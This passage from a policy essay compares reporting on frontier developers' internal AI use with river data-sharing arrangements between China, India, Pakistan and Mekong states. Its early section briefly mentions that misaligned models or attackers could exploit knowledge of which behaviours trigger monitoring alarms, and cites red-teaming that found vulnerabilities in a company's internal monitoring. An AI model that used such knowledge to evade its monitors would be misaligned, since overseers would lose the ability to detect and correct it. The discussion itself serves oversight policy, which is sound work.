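The same division would work for information about use. The public could learn that a company's models write code and generate training data, while a regulator learned which pipelines they work on and how long they run unsupervised. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might also collect industry-wide aggregates. These protect companies' information less than they appear to when few companies take part. If five companies' internal-compute shares average 40 per cent, a company whose own share is 20 per cent can work out that the other four average 45 per cent. This reveals only a little, but a government should probably wait several months before publishing such averages.

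Privacy is a weaker objection to reports on internal models, which mostly concern a company's own staff and systems, than to reports on customer use. A token count identifies nobody, but a category such as "hospitals using the model for virus research" might contain only one customer. Statistical agencies routinely withhold figures for very small groups, and an AI regulator could do the same. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a privacy problem with one internal metric, which relies on software that tracks how researchers spend their time. A law could omit that metric with little loss.

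Information about safeguards could help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models might exploit it too. They distinguish alignment methods, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that try to catch violations. An attacker would gain little from knowing the general method a company uses to train a model to be honest, but knowing the precise behaviour that triggers an alarm could help someone avoid it. Letting trusted outsiders see safeguards can make them stronger. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities. These risks justify limits on publication but not on outside scrutiny.

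The concern about racing pressure is harder to dismiss, because a company that learned a competitor had doubled its compute for automated research might hurry to match it. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can publish normalised summaries and give the exact figures to regulators, or to third parties under confidentiality agreements. Companies also disclose much of this information voluntarily when it makes them look strong. Anthropic, for example, reported a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model, according to Charnock and colleagues. A confidential filing seems less likely to start a race than an announcement like that.

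Companies might also investigate less if they had to report what they found, since a developer that never tests its monitors has no failures to disclose. Confidential review reduces the embarrassment but not the fear of enforcement. Requiring developers to run the tests, rather than only summarize any they have already done, would remove most of the incentive to avoid testing. The internal-use summaries in the *FRONTIER Act* would go partway toward such a requirement.

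### Cost and the ability to use the reports

Nobody has produced a good estimate of what reporting internal use would cost. Charnock and colleagues don't attempt one, but they expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a process. Belfield argues that documenting a training run costs a small fraction of the run itself, because the company already holds the information. That reasoning applies less well to internal use. A company knows its token counts from billing, but it may not record how long each internal agent worked before a person stepped in, or which code changes an expert actually read. Building that tracking could be a major project for a small laboratory, but a much smaller one for a company that has more than $500 million in revenue and has to supervise thousands of agents anyway.

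A regulator also has to understand what it receives. Ten developers answering 15 questions every quarter would produce 600 answers a year, which a few specialists could read. But Kwon and Casper list an option that would require the underlying evaluation data and methods as well as summaries, and reviewing these would take far more staff and expertise. They point to other industries whose regulators have built this capacity. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. Both systems took decades and large budgets to develop, so although they show that a regulator can become expert, they don't establish that California's emergency office could do so soon.

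It is also unclear how a regulator should use the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that Chan and colleagues' metrics leave open what value would indicate excessive risk. For example, no one knows whether it is dangerous if experts review 60 per cent of pipeline changes. That uncertainty is a good reason to hold off on writing an automatic limit into law, but not on collecting the figure, because learning which values precede accidents requires records from before the accidents happen.

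The remaining weakness is verification, which wider reporting doesn't solve. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody could check, but they argue that it has little incentive to mislead because written statements can be used against it later. This seems too generous when a false answer could protect a valuable model and the evidence is on the company's own servers. Their other answer, outside auditing, is better. In early 2026 METR assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which let it examine their strongest internal models. An auditor with that kind of access could compare a sample of the reported figures with the logs.

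The objections support keeping much of this information from the public, and some support starting with a short list. They are much weaker against a confidential, audited report to a regulator. The main drawback of confidentiality is that voters and legislators can't see the details, which California already accepts for its internal-use summaries. A public version with broad ranges, such as whether models usually run alone for minutes or days, would give them something to debate without revealing much to competitors.

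### Checking the eight facts

The table compares China's measures and the filing rules they refer to with the 15 questions from Charnock and colleagues, which are still a proposal. It excludes information that Chinese officials would have to request.

| Fact about use | Chinese measures | Proposal for internal models |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Partly: the type of public service, but not its customers | Yes: the approximate number and seniority of staff with access |
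| Volume of use | No | Partly: shares of internal inference, but no total |
| Tools and permissions | No | Partly: prohibited uses, but no list of systems a model can reach |
| Autonomy | No | Mostly: how long models run unsteered, but not how many copies |
| Safeguards in force | Partly: a self-assessment and a security assessment | Yes: safeguards and how the developer has tested them |
| Internal use | No: exempt | Yes: the tasks and the extent of human review |
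| Changes after release | Partly: changes to the filed details | Mostly: significant changes in internal use, but not in customers' use |
| Incidents and near misses | Partly: illegal content and illegal use | Partly: reporting channels and planned responses, but no count of incidents |

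## Water data from China for the Mekong and the Brahmaputra

Countries downstream of China's dams have much the same problem as a regulator asking about internal AI models, because someone else holds the facts that matter most. China controls the upper reaches of both the Mekong and the Brahmaputra. It has shared water measurements with its neighbours but very little about how it runs its dams.

The Mekong (the Lancang in China) flows from the Tibetan plateau through Yunnan province and then through or along Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. China has built 11 large hydropower dams on its main channel. They store water in the wet season and release it in the dry season, which evens out electricity production and can relieve dry-season shortages. This also weakens the yearly flood that downstream farms and fisheries depend on, and a sudden change at a dam can raise or lower the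 river by metres.

Gauge data are measurements of river level, flow or rainfall taken at a station. Operational data describe how a dam is run: how much water its reservoir holds, how much it is releasing and what the operator plans to do next. A simple water balance connects the two:

change in storage = inflow − outflow − losses

A gauge just below a dam roughly measures the outflow. If the reading drops, either less water is reaching the reservoir or the operator is keeping more of it. To tell which, a forecaster also needs the inflow or the storage.

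*Drought Characteristics of Lancang-Mekong River Basin and the Impacts of Reservoir Regulation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists the total capacity of each of the 11 reservoirs and its "dead storage", the water at the bottom that operators don't normally release. Subtracting dead storage from total capacity leaves about 23 billion cubic metres that operators can hold or release, equal to 41 per cent of the average yearly flow at Jinghong, the dam furthest downstream. Two dams, Xiaowan and Nuozhadu, account for 92 per cent of that volume, so a downstream country could learn most of what it needed to know about storage from how full those two were.

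### Two stations, twice a day

China shares its data with the Mekong River Commission (MRC), an advisory body that Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam set up in 1995. China is a "dialogue partner" rather than a member, as The Third Pole's *Lack of data on dams mars Mekong governance efforts* explains, so it shares data by separate agreement.

Under the first agreement, in 2002, China sent flood-season data from two stations in Yunnan, Jinghong on the main river and Man'an on a tributary. The reporting season originally ran from 15 June to 15 October. Peking University says that a 2013 renewal extended it to run from 1 June to 31 October and made the reports more frequent, and that China supplied the data free of charge.

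On 22 October 2020 China agreed to send data all year. PreventionWeb's *China to provide the Mekong River Commission with year-round water data* says this would include rainfall and river level from the same two stations, twice a day, plus urgent information on any unusual rise or fall in levels and discharges. The extension was useful because the old calendar had left out most of the dry season, when the dams release extra water. But it did not cover reservoir storage, routine releases or operating plans.

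Brian Eyler of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told The Third Pole that China was providing hourly readings from both gauges, but "that's river level not operational data". More frequent readings give people in Thailand a better picture of water that has already left Jinghong, but they don't help anyone predict what the operator will release tomorrow.

### What a forecaster could not work out

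If a storm sends an extra billion cubic metres of water into the Nuozhadu reservoir and there is room for it, the operator can store it all and the river in Thailand may hardly change. If the reservoir is full, the operator has to release the water. Over five days, that would add about 2,300 cubic metres a second to a river that averages about 1,800 at Jinghong. Even with perfect rainfall data, a forecaster couldn't tell which to expect without knowing how much water was already in the reservoir.

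Anoulak Kittikhoun, the MRC's chief executive, used much the same example when he explained to Sixth Tone why downstream countries want reservoir data. He said China had not yet shared the data, and that people used to regard dam operation as "very sovereign and independent". Governments may also want to keep operating plans private for commercial or security reasons, but those reasons apply less to a weekly storage level than to a detailed generation schedule.

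China has sometimes given notice of major changes. Cambodianess' *Mekong water levels sink to record low* reports that in July 2019 China told the Commission that the outflow from Jinghong would fall from between 1,050 and 1,250 cubic metres a second to between 504 and 600. A forecaster could use those figures to work out, before any gauge recorded the drop, that about 50 million fewer cubic metres would arrive each day. China can therefore share operational data in a usable form, but it decides when to do so.

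### Did the dams cause the 2019 drought?

That July, the Mekong fell to record lows when it should have been rising. The Commission mainly blamed the weather. June rainfall at Chiang Saen, the first Thai gauge below China, was about 67 per cent of its 2006–2018 average, according to Smart Water Magazine's *Mekong water levels reach low record*. The Commission also named reduced flow from China as a possible factor.

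The argument became much more heated in April 2020, when two American researchers published *Monitoring the Quantity of Water Flowing Through the Upper Mekong Basin* (Basist and Williams, 2020) with US State Department funding. They tried to estimate how high the river would have been at Chiang Saen without dams. Most people call the paper the Eyes on Earth study, after Basist's company.

They had no Chinese reservoir data, so they used satellites that measure the natural microwave emission of the ground. Liquid water near the surface reduces this emission, which gives an index of how wet the land is. They averaged the index over the upper basin for the current month and the two before it, because melting snow and groundwater take weeks to reach the gauge. They then fitted it to 60 monthly river heights from 1997 to 2001, before the largest dams existed:

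H = 0.92 + 0.55W + 0.95W²

Here H is the height of the river in metres and W is the wetness index. The formula predicts a height of about 2.4 metres at a wetness of 1 and about 5.8 metres at 2. The height more than doubles because rain that dry soil would absorb runs off saturated soil into the river. The formula explained 89 per cent of the variation in height, with a standard error of 0.67 metres. The fit is good partly because wetness and river height both rise every wet season.

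Basist and Williams applied the formula to the whole record from 1992 to September 2019 and attributed the gap between predicted and measured heights to dams or other withdrawals. They concluded that 126.44 metres of river height was "missing", a running total that averages about 38 centimetres a month. They had no way to convert height into volume, so they couldn't check whether the reservoirs were big enough to hold the missing water.

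They found that natural flow from the upper basin was above average in 2019, while the dams severely restricted the river in the wet season. Eyler and Weatherby (2020) went further in *New Evidence*, a Stimson Center article whose subtitle said China had turned off the tap.

### The Commission's objections and the Chinese study

According to Cambodianess, the Commission replied on 21 April with a 13-page commentary arguing that more scientific evidence was needed to blame the drought largely on the dams. A summary reproduced in NARDT's *Understanding the Mekong Rivier's hydrological conditions* (2020) objects that a formula calibrated on five years of data can't capture how rain becomes river flow. It attributes the drought mostly to a monsoon that arrived late and left early, and to an El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific) that raised temperatures and evaporation.

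The Commission also pointed out that more water than usual had come from China in the dry seasons of 2019 and 2020. This is a weak reply, because Basist and Williams had found the same surplus and were complaining about the wet season. Both sides agreed that the dams move water from the wet season to the dry one. The Commission conceded that poor information about how countries operate their dams had made short-term effects hard to forecast.

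Tian and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and a Chinese water research institute, published their own analysis in July 2020. They divided the basin into 651 small watersheds and simulated how rain, snowmelt and soil produced each day's flow. They tuned the model to daily flows at eight stations from 1991 to 1996, and it performed well when they tested it on the next five years. The model represented physical processes much more fully than the wetness formula did, and it used rainfall data directly.

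They found that the Chinese part of the basin received 680 millimetres of rain in 2019, about 25 per cent below average, and that its drought peaked in June. This contradicts the claim of above-average natural flow. They also calculated how much of the river's natural yearly flow comes from the Lancang:

| Station | Share of yearly flow from the Lancang | Fall in flow if dams held back half the Lancang's water |
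|---|---|---|
| Chiang Saen, Thailand | 64.4% | 32% |
| Nong Khai, Thailand | 39.5% | 20% |
| Stung Treng, Cambodia | 14.3% | 7% |

The last column is simple arithmetic on their shares, and its values would differ by season. It suggests China's dams could have made the drought much worse in northern Thailand but could account for only a small part of it in Cambodia.

The Chinese study compares natural and actual flow at Chiang Saen as averages over 2010–2019, but not for the 2019 wet season, the period in dispute. The averages confirm that the dams reduce wet-season flow. The study also argues that the dams generally relieve drought because most moderate and severe droughts occur in the dry season, but the 2019 drought was worst in the wet season. The study acknowledges data from Huaneng Lancang River Hydropower, the dams' operator, but gives only the reservoirs' capacities, not how much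 water they held in 2019.

China's seasonal sharing of gauge data already covered June to October 2019, but the dispute still arose because two river gauges couldn't show how much water had gone into storage. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Beyond Water Data Sharing, Mekong-Lancang River Needs Accountable Water Governance* also judges that the data China released before 2020 were too incomplete to determine the dams' role in low flows. Monthly storage figures for Xiaowan and Nuozhadu would probably have settled most of the dispute.

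### An error in the satellite data

The 126-metre figure turned out to be wrong. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland and the Commission pointed out that the model predicted too much natural flow. Eyes on Earth and the Stimson Center then found that more water was missing than China's dams could hold. The Stimson Center's *Consultative processes lead to more accurate monitoring of the Mekong* describes their year-long search for it. They ruled out diversion to other rivers and found that irrigation and evaporation were too small to explain the difference.

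The error came from the satellite record. Eyes on Earth had averaged data from morning and afternoon passes, but the morning pass had drifted earlier over the years, which biased the index. When the company used only the afternoon passes, most of the growing deficit disappeared, and dry-season releases roughly matched the water held back in the wet season.

The Stimson Center says the corrected model supports its original finding that Chinese dams blocked a natural wet-season pulse between July and November 2019. That seems only partly right. In a later review of its monitoring, the Center reported that natural wet-season peaks from 2019 to 2021 would have been considerably lower than in most earlier years, which is hard to reconcile with above-average flow in 2019. The Center also reported that actual levels at Chiang Saen and Vientiane were well below even those natural levels.

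Most likely, therefore, a severe shortage of rain lowered the river, and dams filling their reservoirs lowered it further, especially near the Chinese border. The size of the dams' effect is still uncertain because outsiders have had to estimate the natural flow with models.

### Watching the reservoirs from space

The Stimson Center and Eyes on Earth launched the Mekong Dam Monitor, a public website, in late 2020. It combines the wetness index and river gauges with satellite images that can be taken through cloud, which covers the region for much of the wet season. A reservoir's outline in an image, combined with a map of the valley's shape, gives its water level and volume. Comparing these figures for two dates shows whether the operator stored or released water. If a reservoir with a surface of 200 square kilometres drops by 5 metres, about a billion cubic metres has left it.

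This supplies much of what China's agreement leaves out, though as estimates:

| Information | China's 2020 agreement | Satellite monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| River level below the last Chinese dam | Yes, twice a day | Relies on gauges |
| Water held in each reservoir | No | Estimated from images |
| Past releases | Only unusual changes | Inferred from changes in storage |
| Planned releases | Only some urgent notices | No |

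On 28 May 2021 the Monitor's staff detected a 1.3-metre change in river level after a sudden restriction at Jinghong. They warned communities downstream about 48 hours before the change reached them, and Thailand's water command centre issued its own alert five hours later, citing the Monitor. The warning helped, but people could have had more notice if the dam's operator had announced the restriction when planning it.

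Satellite monitoring also depends on other people's measurements. The Stimson Center's *Mekong Dam Monitor 2024 Progress Report* explains that the team combines its estimates with the Commission's public data wherever possible, partly because governments in the region already accept those data. Outsiders found the error from the drifting satellite, for example, by comparing the model with river gauges, and they would have found it sooner with China's own storage records.

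### Joint studies and the 2026 memorandum

China and the Commission have since worked on a joint study of the river's changing flow. Its first phase, presented in October 2023, found that water infrastructure had helped raise dry-season flows and lower flood-season flows, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *MRC release Mekong study collaboration now essential*. Bangkok Tribune adds that climate was the other main factor and that the two interact.

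This didn't end the disagreement. In 2024 Tian cited the joint study when he attributed the 2019–2020 drought mainly to El Niño rather than to reservoirs (The World and Vietnam Report, *Climate change significantly impacts Lancang-Mekong River Basin hydrology, says expert*, 2024). The two positions are compatible if "drought" means a lack of rain, since dams can't cause that. But people who live beside the river usually use the word to mean a lack of water in the river, which a dam can cause.

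As its title indicates, the Post's report presents closer collaboration as the study's main lesson. Tian and colleagues had already recommended in 2020 that the countries operate their reservoirs jointly and build one flood and drought forecasting system for the whole basin. Coordinated releases have a precedent. In March 2016, China released water from Jinghong to relieve a drought downstream (Grünwald, 2021, *Lancang-Mekong Cooperation*). Joint operation would require much more than gauge data, because the countries would have to know how full the reservoirs are to coordinate releases.

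Gary Lee of the campaign group International Rivers wanted the joint study to recommend changes to how China runs its dams, according to The Third Pole. Better information only helps people prepare, so a farmer who knows two days ahead that the river will drop still loses the water.

On 19 November 2026 all six countries signed a memorandum on sharing hydrological information from 24 stations. Seven of the stations are in Cambodia, six each in Laos and Thailand, two each in China and Vietnam, and one in Myanmar, according to VietnamPlus' *Mekong–Lancang Ministerial Meeting promotes water information sharing*. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *6 quốc gia Mekong* reports that the data are to be shared in real time. The memorandum brings every country on the river into one arrangement, but China still contributes data from two stations.

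At the same meeting, Vietnam asked for data on reservoir operations and for advance notice before dams release or store water. It raised reservoir data again the next day at the Commission's council. VietnamPlus' *Mekong River cooperation strengthened to safeguard regional water security* (2026) reports that delegates met there amid warnings that a strong El Niño might emerge by the end of the year. If it does, the region could face another argument like the one in 2019, with better gauges but still no official storage figures.

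### The Brahmaputra and the missing data of 2017

India is upstream of Pakistan on the Indus but downstream of China on the Brahmaputra. The Brahmaputra crosses Tibet as the Yarlung Tsangpo, turns sharply through a deep gorge at the Great Bend, and enters the Indian state of Arunachal Pradesh before flowing through Assam to Bangladesh. Its floods regularly displace many people in Assam.

Under a memorandum first signed in 2002, China sent India water level, flow and rainfall data from three stations in Tibet: Nugesha, Yangcun and Nuxia. China originally sent the data from 1 June to 15 October each year, and the two governments later moved the start to 15 May. India paid about 8.2 million rupees (roughly $125,000) a year, according to Indian press reports. The Mekong countries received their data free. As on the Mekong, the regular data covered river conditions but not dam operations.

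India's foreign ministry said on 18 August 2017 that it had received no data from China since the season began on 15 May. Indian and Chinese troops had been facing each other since mid-June at Doklam, a disputed plateau near Bhutan, and many Indian commentators concluded that China was withholding the data as punishment. In September, China's foreign ministry said that floods had damaged the equipment the year before and that repairs and upgrades had interrupted data collection.

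Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Officials in Bangladesh told the BBC that they were still receiving Chinese data on the same river, which counts against a general breakdown, although the data may have come from different stations. The data for India were already a month late when the standoff began, so the standoff doesn't explain the initial delay. A political motive remains possible, because relations had soured before then, and India had refused to attend China's Belt and Road summit in mid-May. An automatic log of when each station was working would have made the technical explanation easy to check.

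China resumed sharing data in 2018, and that June it renewed the memorandum with India. The new version also covered data from outside the flood season if the water rose above an agreed level. It expired in June 2023, and in August 2025 the two governments were still discussing a renewal.

Meanwhile, China had begun a much larger project in July 2025, five hydropower stations at the Great Bend with a planned cost of 1.2 trillion yuan (about $167 billion). Chinese officials expect the stations to produce about 300 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times the output of the Three Gorges Dam, and say the stations will not harm countries downstream. The river gets much of its water from monsoon rain south of the border, which limits how far the dams could dry it out. A sudden release of water could still be dangerous in Arunachal Pradesh, close to the border.

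Renewing the old memorandum would do little about that danger. All three of its stations are upstream of the gorge, so they can measure the water flowing towards the new project but not the water it releases. On the Mekong, by contrast, the Jinghong gauge is below the last Chinese dam. India would need a gauge between the new power stations and the border, as well as notice of planned releases.

In August 2025 China agreed, on humanitarian grounds, to share hydrological information with India in emergencies. This could save lives if a landslide blocked the river or a dam were about to fail. But it doesn't replace daily flood-season readings, and China would usually know about an emergency first.

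## Data exchange under the Indus Waters Treaty

In the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank brokered, India and Pakistan agreed to exchange much of the information that China's downstream neighbours still lack, including daily reservoir releases and the designs of planned dams. The treaty gives India the eastern rivers (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan most of the water in the western ones (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). India may build hydropower plants on the western rivers before they enter Pakistan, within limits on how it designs and runs them, and Pakistan needs information from India to check that India is keeping to those limits. The treaty stayed in force through several wars, but India placed it "in abeyance" in April 2025.

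### What the two countries must send

Article VI requires each country to send the other five sets of daily figures:

| Daily figures | What the other country can learn |
|---|---|
| River level and flow at every observation site | How much water is in the river at each point |
| Water taken for, or released from, reservoirs | Whether an operator is storing water or letting it go |
| Withdrawals at the heads of government canals | How much water irrigation takes |
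| Water that canals discharge unused | How much of those withdrawals farmers didn't get |
| Deliveries from link canals | How much water moves from one river to another |

Each country compiles these figures monthly and has up to three months after the end of the month to send them. The figure for a release on 1 January might therefore not reach the other country until the end of April, which is early enough to check compliance but too late for flood warning. Either country can ask for any figures it needs for operations to be sent as often as daily.

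Article VI also lets either country request further data about the rivers, the other's canal and reservoir operations, or any provision of the treaty. The other must supply the data if they are available, but it doesn't have to collect new data. Under Article IV, each country must warn the other of floods and exceptional reservoir releases as far in advance as practicable.

Both countries have these duties. An arbitration document on the website of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which provides the secretariat for their disputes, lists India's rights to daily data on the eastern rivers and to notice of Pakistani works. But India is mostly upstream, so it has much less use for this information than Pakistan has for India's.

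### Checking how India runs a dam

The reservoir figures matter because the treaty limits how long India can hold water back. Most Indian plants on the western rivers are run-of-river plants, which use the river's natural flow and store little. Over any seven days, such a plant must release as much water as it receives. In any 24 hours, it must generally release between 30 and 130 per cent of what arrived. If 20 million cubic metres reach a plant in a day, the operator must release between 6 million and 26 million under this rule.

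Pakistan could test both rules using flow readings from above the dam and release figures from the dam itself. Its own downstream gauges couldn't do this alone, as the 2019 dispute on the Mekong showed.

But India's staff took the readings, so Pakistan also needed a way to check them. The treaty created a Permanent Indus Commission with one commissioner from each country, either of whom can ask for a prompt inspection of a site. An inspector can check the current height of a spillway gate but can't tell from it how much water went through last month.

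### Advance notice and the Kishenganga dispute

Article VII requires each country to notify the other of any engineering work that would interfere with the rivers and, in its own opinion, affect the other materially. It must also provide enough of its available data for the other to judge the work's effects. If it thinks the effect would be immaterial, it has to provide data only on request.

The annexures leave less to India's judgement. Under Annexure D, India must send Pakistan the design of a new run-of-river plant at least six months before starting construction in the river. The required details include the river's measured flows, the reservoir's capacity, and the dimensions of the dam, outlets and intakes. If Pakistan doesn't object within three months, it is treated as having no objection. Annexure E requires similar notice for storage dams.

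These rules gave Pakistan years to examine India's Kishenganga plant, on a tributary of the Jhelum. SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty* traces the project to 1994, when Pakistan began asking questions and raising objections. In 2006 India told Pakistan it had redesigned the plant, with a dam 35.48 metres high and tunnels that would carry water to another tributary of the Jhelum, generating power from a 666-metre drop along the way. The water would still reach Pakistan, but it would bypass a stretch of river where Pakistan was planning its own hydropower plant.

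Pakistan took the case to arbitration in 2010. In February 2013 the arbitrators unanimously upheld India's right to divert the water, but said they needed more data from both countries to decide how much India must leave in the river. In December they set the minimum at 9 cubic metres a second. India opened the plant in 2018.

The countries still disagreed about "pondage", the small amount of water a run-of-river plant may store to generate more power when demand is high. The treaty limits pondage to twice what the plant needs for its firm power, which is roughly the output it can sustain when the river is low. Calculating how much it needs requires assumptions about when the plant will run.

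For example, a 330-megawatt plant with Kishenganga's 666-metre drop uses about 56 cubic metres of water a second at full power, assuming 90 per cent efficiency. Suppose only 14 cubic metres a second are available in winter. If the plant runs for six hours each evening, it must store the flow from the other 18 hours, about 900,000 cubic metres. If it instead runs for 42 hours at the end of each week, it needs seven times as much storage. The treaty's daily release limits would normally rule out the weekly schedule, but the example shows how a designer could justify a larger reservoir by changing an assumption about demand.

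Both countries could see the design of the proposed reservoir but disagreed about which assumptions the treaty allowed, so more design data could not have settled the dispute. The detail gave Pakistan something specific to challenge, and the three-month deadline gave it a reason to object early. This delayed projects that India believed the treaty permitted. But a dispute over drawings is much easier to fix than one over a finished dam, so some of the litigation was a sign that the notice rules were working.

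### What stopped in 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India announced it would hold the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" ended its support for cross-border terrorism.

India no longer considers itself bound to share data or hold meetings under the treaty, according to Asianet Newsable. That position covers all five sets of daily figures, answers to Pakistan's requests and notice of new works. There doesn't seem to be a public list of which data stopped and when, so it is unclear whether every series ended at once. The commission had already stopped working normally. The treaty requires it to meet every year, but its last meeting was in May 2022.

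India has continued to send some flood warnings. ISSRA, a Pakistani defence research institute, writes in *Implementing the Indus Water Treaty’s Data-Exchange Regime* that India sends them through its diplomatic missions on humanitarian grounds. Pakistan's foreign ministry said it received one this way on 24 August 2025, during the monsoon floods. ISSRA argues that this conflicts with the treaty, which makes the commissioners the regular channel. The legal basis matters more than the channel, because India can stop sending humanitarian warnings whenever it likes. China's 2025 offer to share emergency data with India has much the same weakness.

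Flood warnings also can't explain ordinary rises and falls in the river. Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026) reports that Pakistan's commissioner had written to his Indian counterpart four times about fluctuations in the Chenab by the end of June 2026. Satellites may not help much, because a run-of-river reservoir can fill and empty between images.

It is therefore hard to tell how much India's actions have reduced Pakistan's water supply. Pakistani authorities forecast a 22 per cent shortage for the 2026–27 summer crop season, and official documents blamed India's "short supplies in the Chenab River", according to DNA India's *Pakistan Faces Devastation*. The authorities had forecast a shortage of up to 21 per cent for the previous season, but floods and snowmelt prevented the feared crisis. Weather could account for much of the change, whether supply rises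 or falls. India's reservoir figures would help separate the effect of the weather from that of India's actions.

### What the arbitrators have ruled

Two bodies are considering the dispute over Kishenganga and Ratle, a larger plant that India is building on the Chenab. India asked for a neutral expert to decide the technical questions, while Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration. The World Bank appointed the expert and the court's chairman in 2022, although it warned that running both processes at once posed "practical and legal challenges" (Khan, 2026, *The river in between*). India has never recognised the court and argues that the treaty doesn't allow parallel proceedings.

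The court has continued the case without India. In June 2025 it held that the abeyance didn't affect its power to hear the case, according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension* (2025). That August it ruled that India must generally let the western rivers flow to Pakistan and that exceptions for hydropower are narrow.

The Court of Arbitration addressed maximum pondage in an award of 15 May 2026, summarised in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). India must base its pondage calculation on a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible" projection of how the plant will run. The court presumes that a schedule is acceptable if it follows actual peaks in demand. India must justify any other schedule with specific information and data. This would make it harder to use unrealistic projections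 to justify a larger reservoir, but it also requires India to disclose more at a time when it is refusing to share any data.

In March 2026 Pakistan asked the court to rule whether the treaty was still in force, according to The Wire. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) records that India did not respond to an invitation to the hearing in April. On 31 August the court ruled unanimously that the treaty "remains fully in force" because neither country can suspend or end it alone.

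Daily Sabah's *Int'l panel rules India to comply with water-sharing with Pakistan* reports that the court rejected India's public argument about terrorism because, even if the allegations were true, they would not amount to a material breach of a water treaty that doesn't address terrorism or the use of force. The court also rejected India's public arguments based on sovereignty, population growth, clean energy needs and climate change. If the whole treaty is in force, India still owes Pakistan the Article VI data.

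The court also barred India from pouring concrete for Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision. India must report any change in the construction schedule to Pakistan, the expert and the court, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). This new, much narrower reporting duty is meant to stop India from finishing the disputed parts before anyone has ruled on them.

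The neutral expert, Michel Lino, decided in January 2025 which questions he could hear, but he has not yet ruled on whether the designs comply. His process seems to have continued after the abeyance, because in July 2026 the Permanent Court of Arbitration announced a modelling exercise and a fifth meeting in the case, although The Indian Express' *India must uphold Indus Waters Treaty, international court rules* reports that it stopped. His final decision is due in July 2027.

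### Why a broad duty did not last

India called the court illegally constituted and said its rulings would have no effect on Indian projects (Latif, *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*, 2026). In October, Khan found that India's terms for restoring the treaty had not changed. At the opening of Pakistan Water Week 2026, the chairman of Pakistan's Senate repeated that the treaty was still binding (Arab News, *Pakistan won’t allow water to be used as ‘instrument of geopolitical pressure’*, 2026). Pakistan has therefore won a ruling that India owes it the data, but the exchange has not resumed.

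Article VI has required the same five sets of figures since 1960, so the range of data it covers can't explain why the treaty survived the wars of 1965 and 1971 but not the crisis of 2025. Relations between India and Pakistan are only part of the explanation, because they were at least as bad during those wars. India also had to decide that it could accept the consequences of stopping.

India lost little directly when it stopped sharing data. It gave up Pakistani readings that it hardly needed, and the treaty sets no penalty for missing data. Pakistan's main remedy was arbitration, and a ruling on the treaty's status came 16 months after India's announcement. Pakistan has threatened to treat any attempt to block or divert its water as an act of war, but that threat doesn't cover withholding data on reservoir releases.

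General international law offers Pakistan only a limited fallback. Just Security's *Himalayan Water Disputes Awaken the Tensions and Promises* argues that upstream countries often face few obstacles to leaving river treaties. It cites the legal scholar Stephen McCaffrey's view that customary law, which binds countries even without a treaty, is best reflected in three duties: to share a river equitably, to avoid significant harm, and to notify neighbours of planned works. On that view, India might still have to announce a new dam, but none of these duties would require it to share the monthly operating figures.

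India tied the abeyance to terrorism when it suspended the treaty the day after the Pahalgam attack, and it could have suspended a narrower treaty with no design rules just as easily. The detailed design rules may still have helped to weaken the treaty. India formally asked to renegotiate it in 2023 and again in 2024, after years of litigation over Kishenganga and Ratle.

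## How river data agreements compare with compute and capability reporting

China's agreements with its neighbours cover far less than the Indus Waters Treaty does, and surveys of other shared rivers suggest that limited agreements like China's are more common. Countries often share data on how much water is in a river, but much less often on what they are doing with it.

### What countries on shared rivers exchange

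New Security Beat's *Water Cooperation is Under Threat* (2026) counts more than 800 treaties on shared waters and 120 basin organisations, but a treaty doesn't necessarily require countries to send data. Andrea Gerlak, Jonathan Lautze and Mark Giordano examined 287 agreements signed between 1900 and 2007 and found that 37 per cent provided for direct exchange, according to a summary by IISD (2013), a sustainable development institute. The others relied on indirect methods such as prior notification. Of the agreements with data exchange, only 29 per cent called for regular exchange. If that share refers to direct exchange, about 31 of the 287 agreements required countries to send data regularly.

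Treaty texts also don't show what data countries actually send. To find out, Mukuyu, Lautze and colleagues (2020), in *The Devil's in the Details*, surveyed the organisations that manage shared rivers. Of the world's 286 shared basins, they looked for those with a treaty that mentions data exchange and an organisation that has its own secretariat and a basin-wide mandate. They contacted 32 organisations and received substantive replies from 25 between July and October 2019.

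| Data | Basins that exchange it | Basins that exchange it at least daily |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | 19 (76%) | 10 |
| Acidity and electrical conductivity | 11 (44%) | Not given |
| Water stored behind dams | 9 (36%) | 7 |
| Groundwater level | 8 (32%) | 0 |
| Withdrawals of surface water | 7 (28%) | 3 |

At least ten of the 25 basins therefore exchange data on river flow but not on dam storage, although some of them may have no large dam. China's arrangement on the Mekong fits this pattern. The Indus treaty requires daily figures for both reservoir releases and canal withdrawals, which is much more than most of these basins exchange.

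Few basins exchange groundwater levels either, and those are a natural condition, so secrecy about dams can't be the whole explanation. Cost matters too. *Data sharing in transboundary waters*, a policy brief on the same survey from the International Water Management Institute (IWMI), notes that some data go unshared because nobody collects them. That reason is weaker for dam storage, which operators need to know anyway. Seven of the nine basins that exchange storage figures do so at least daily, which suggests that sending them is fairly easy once countries are willing.

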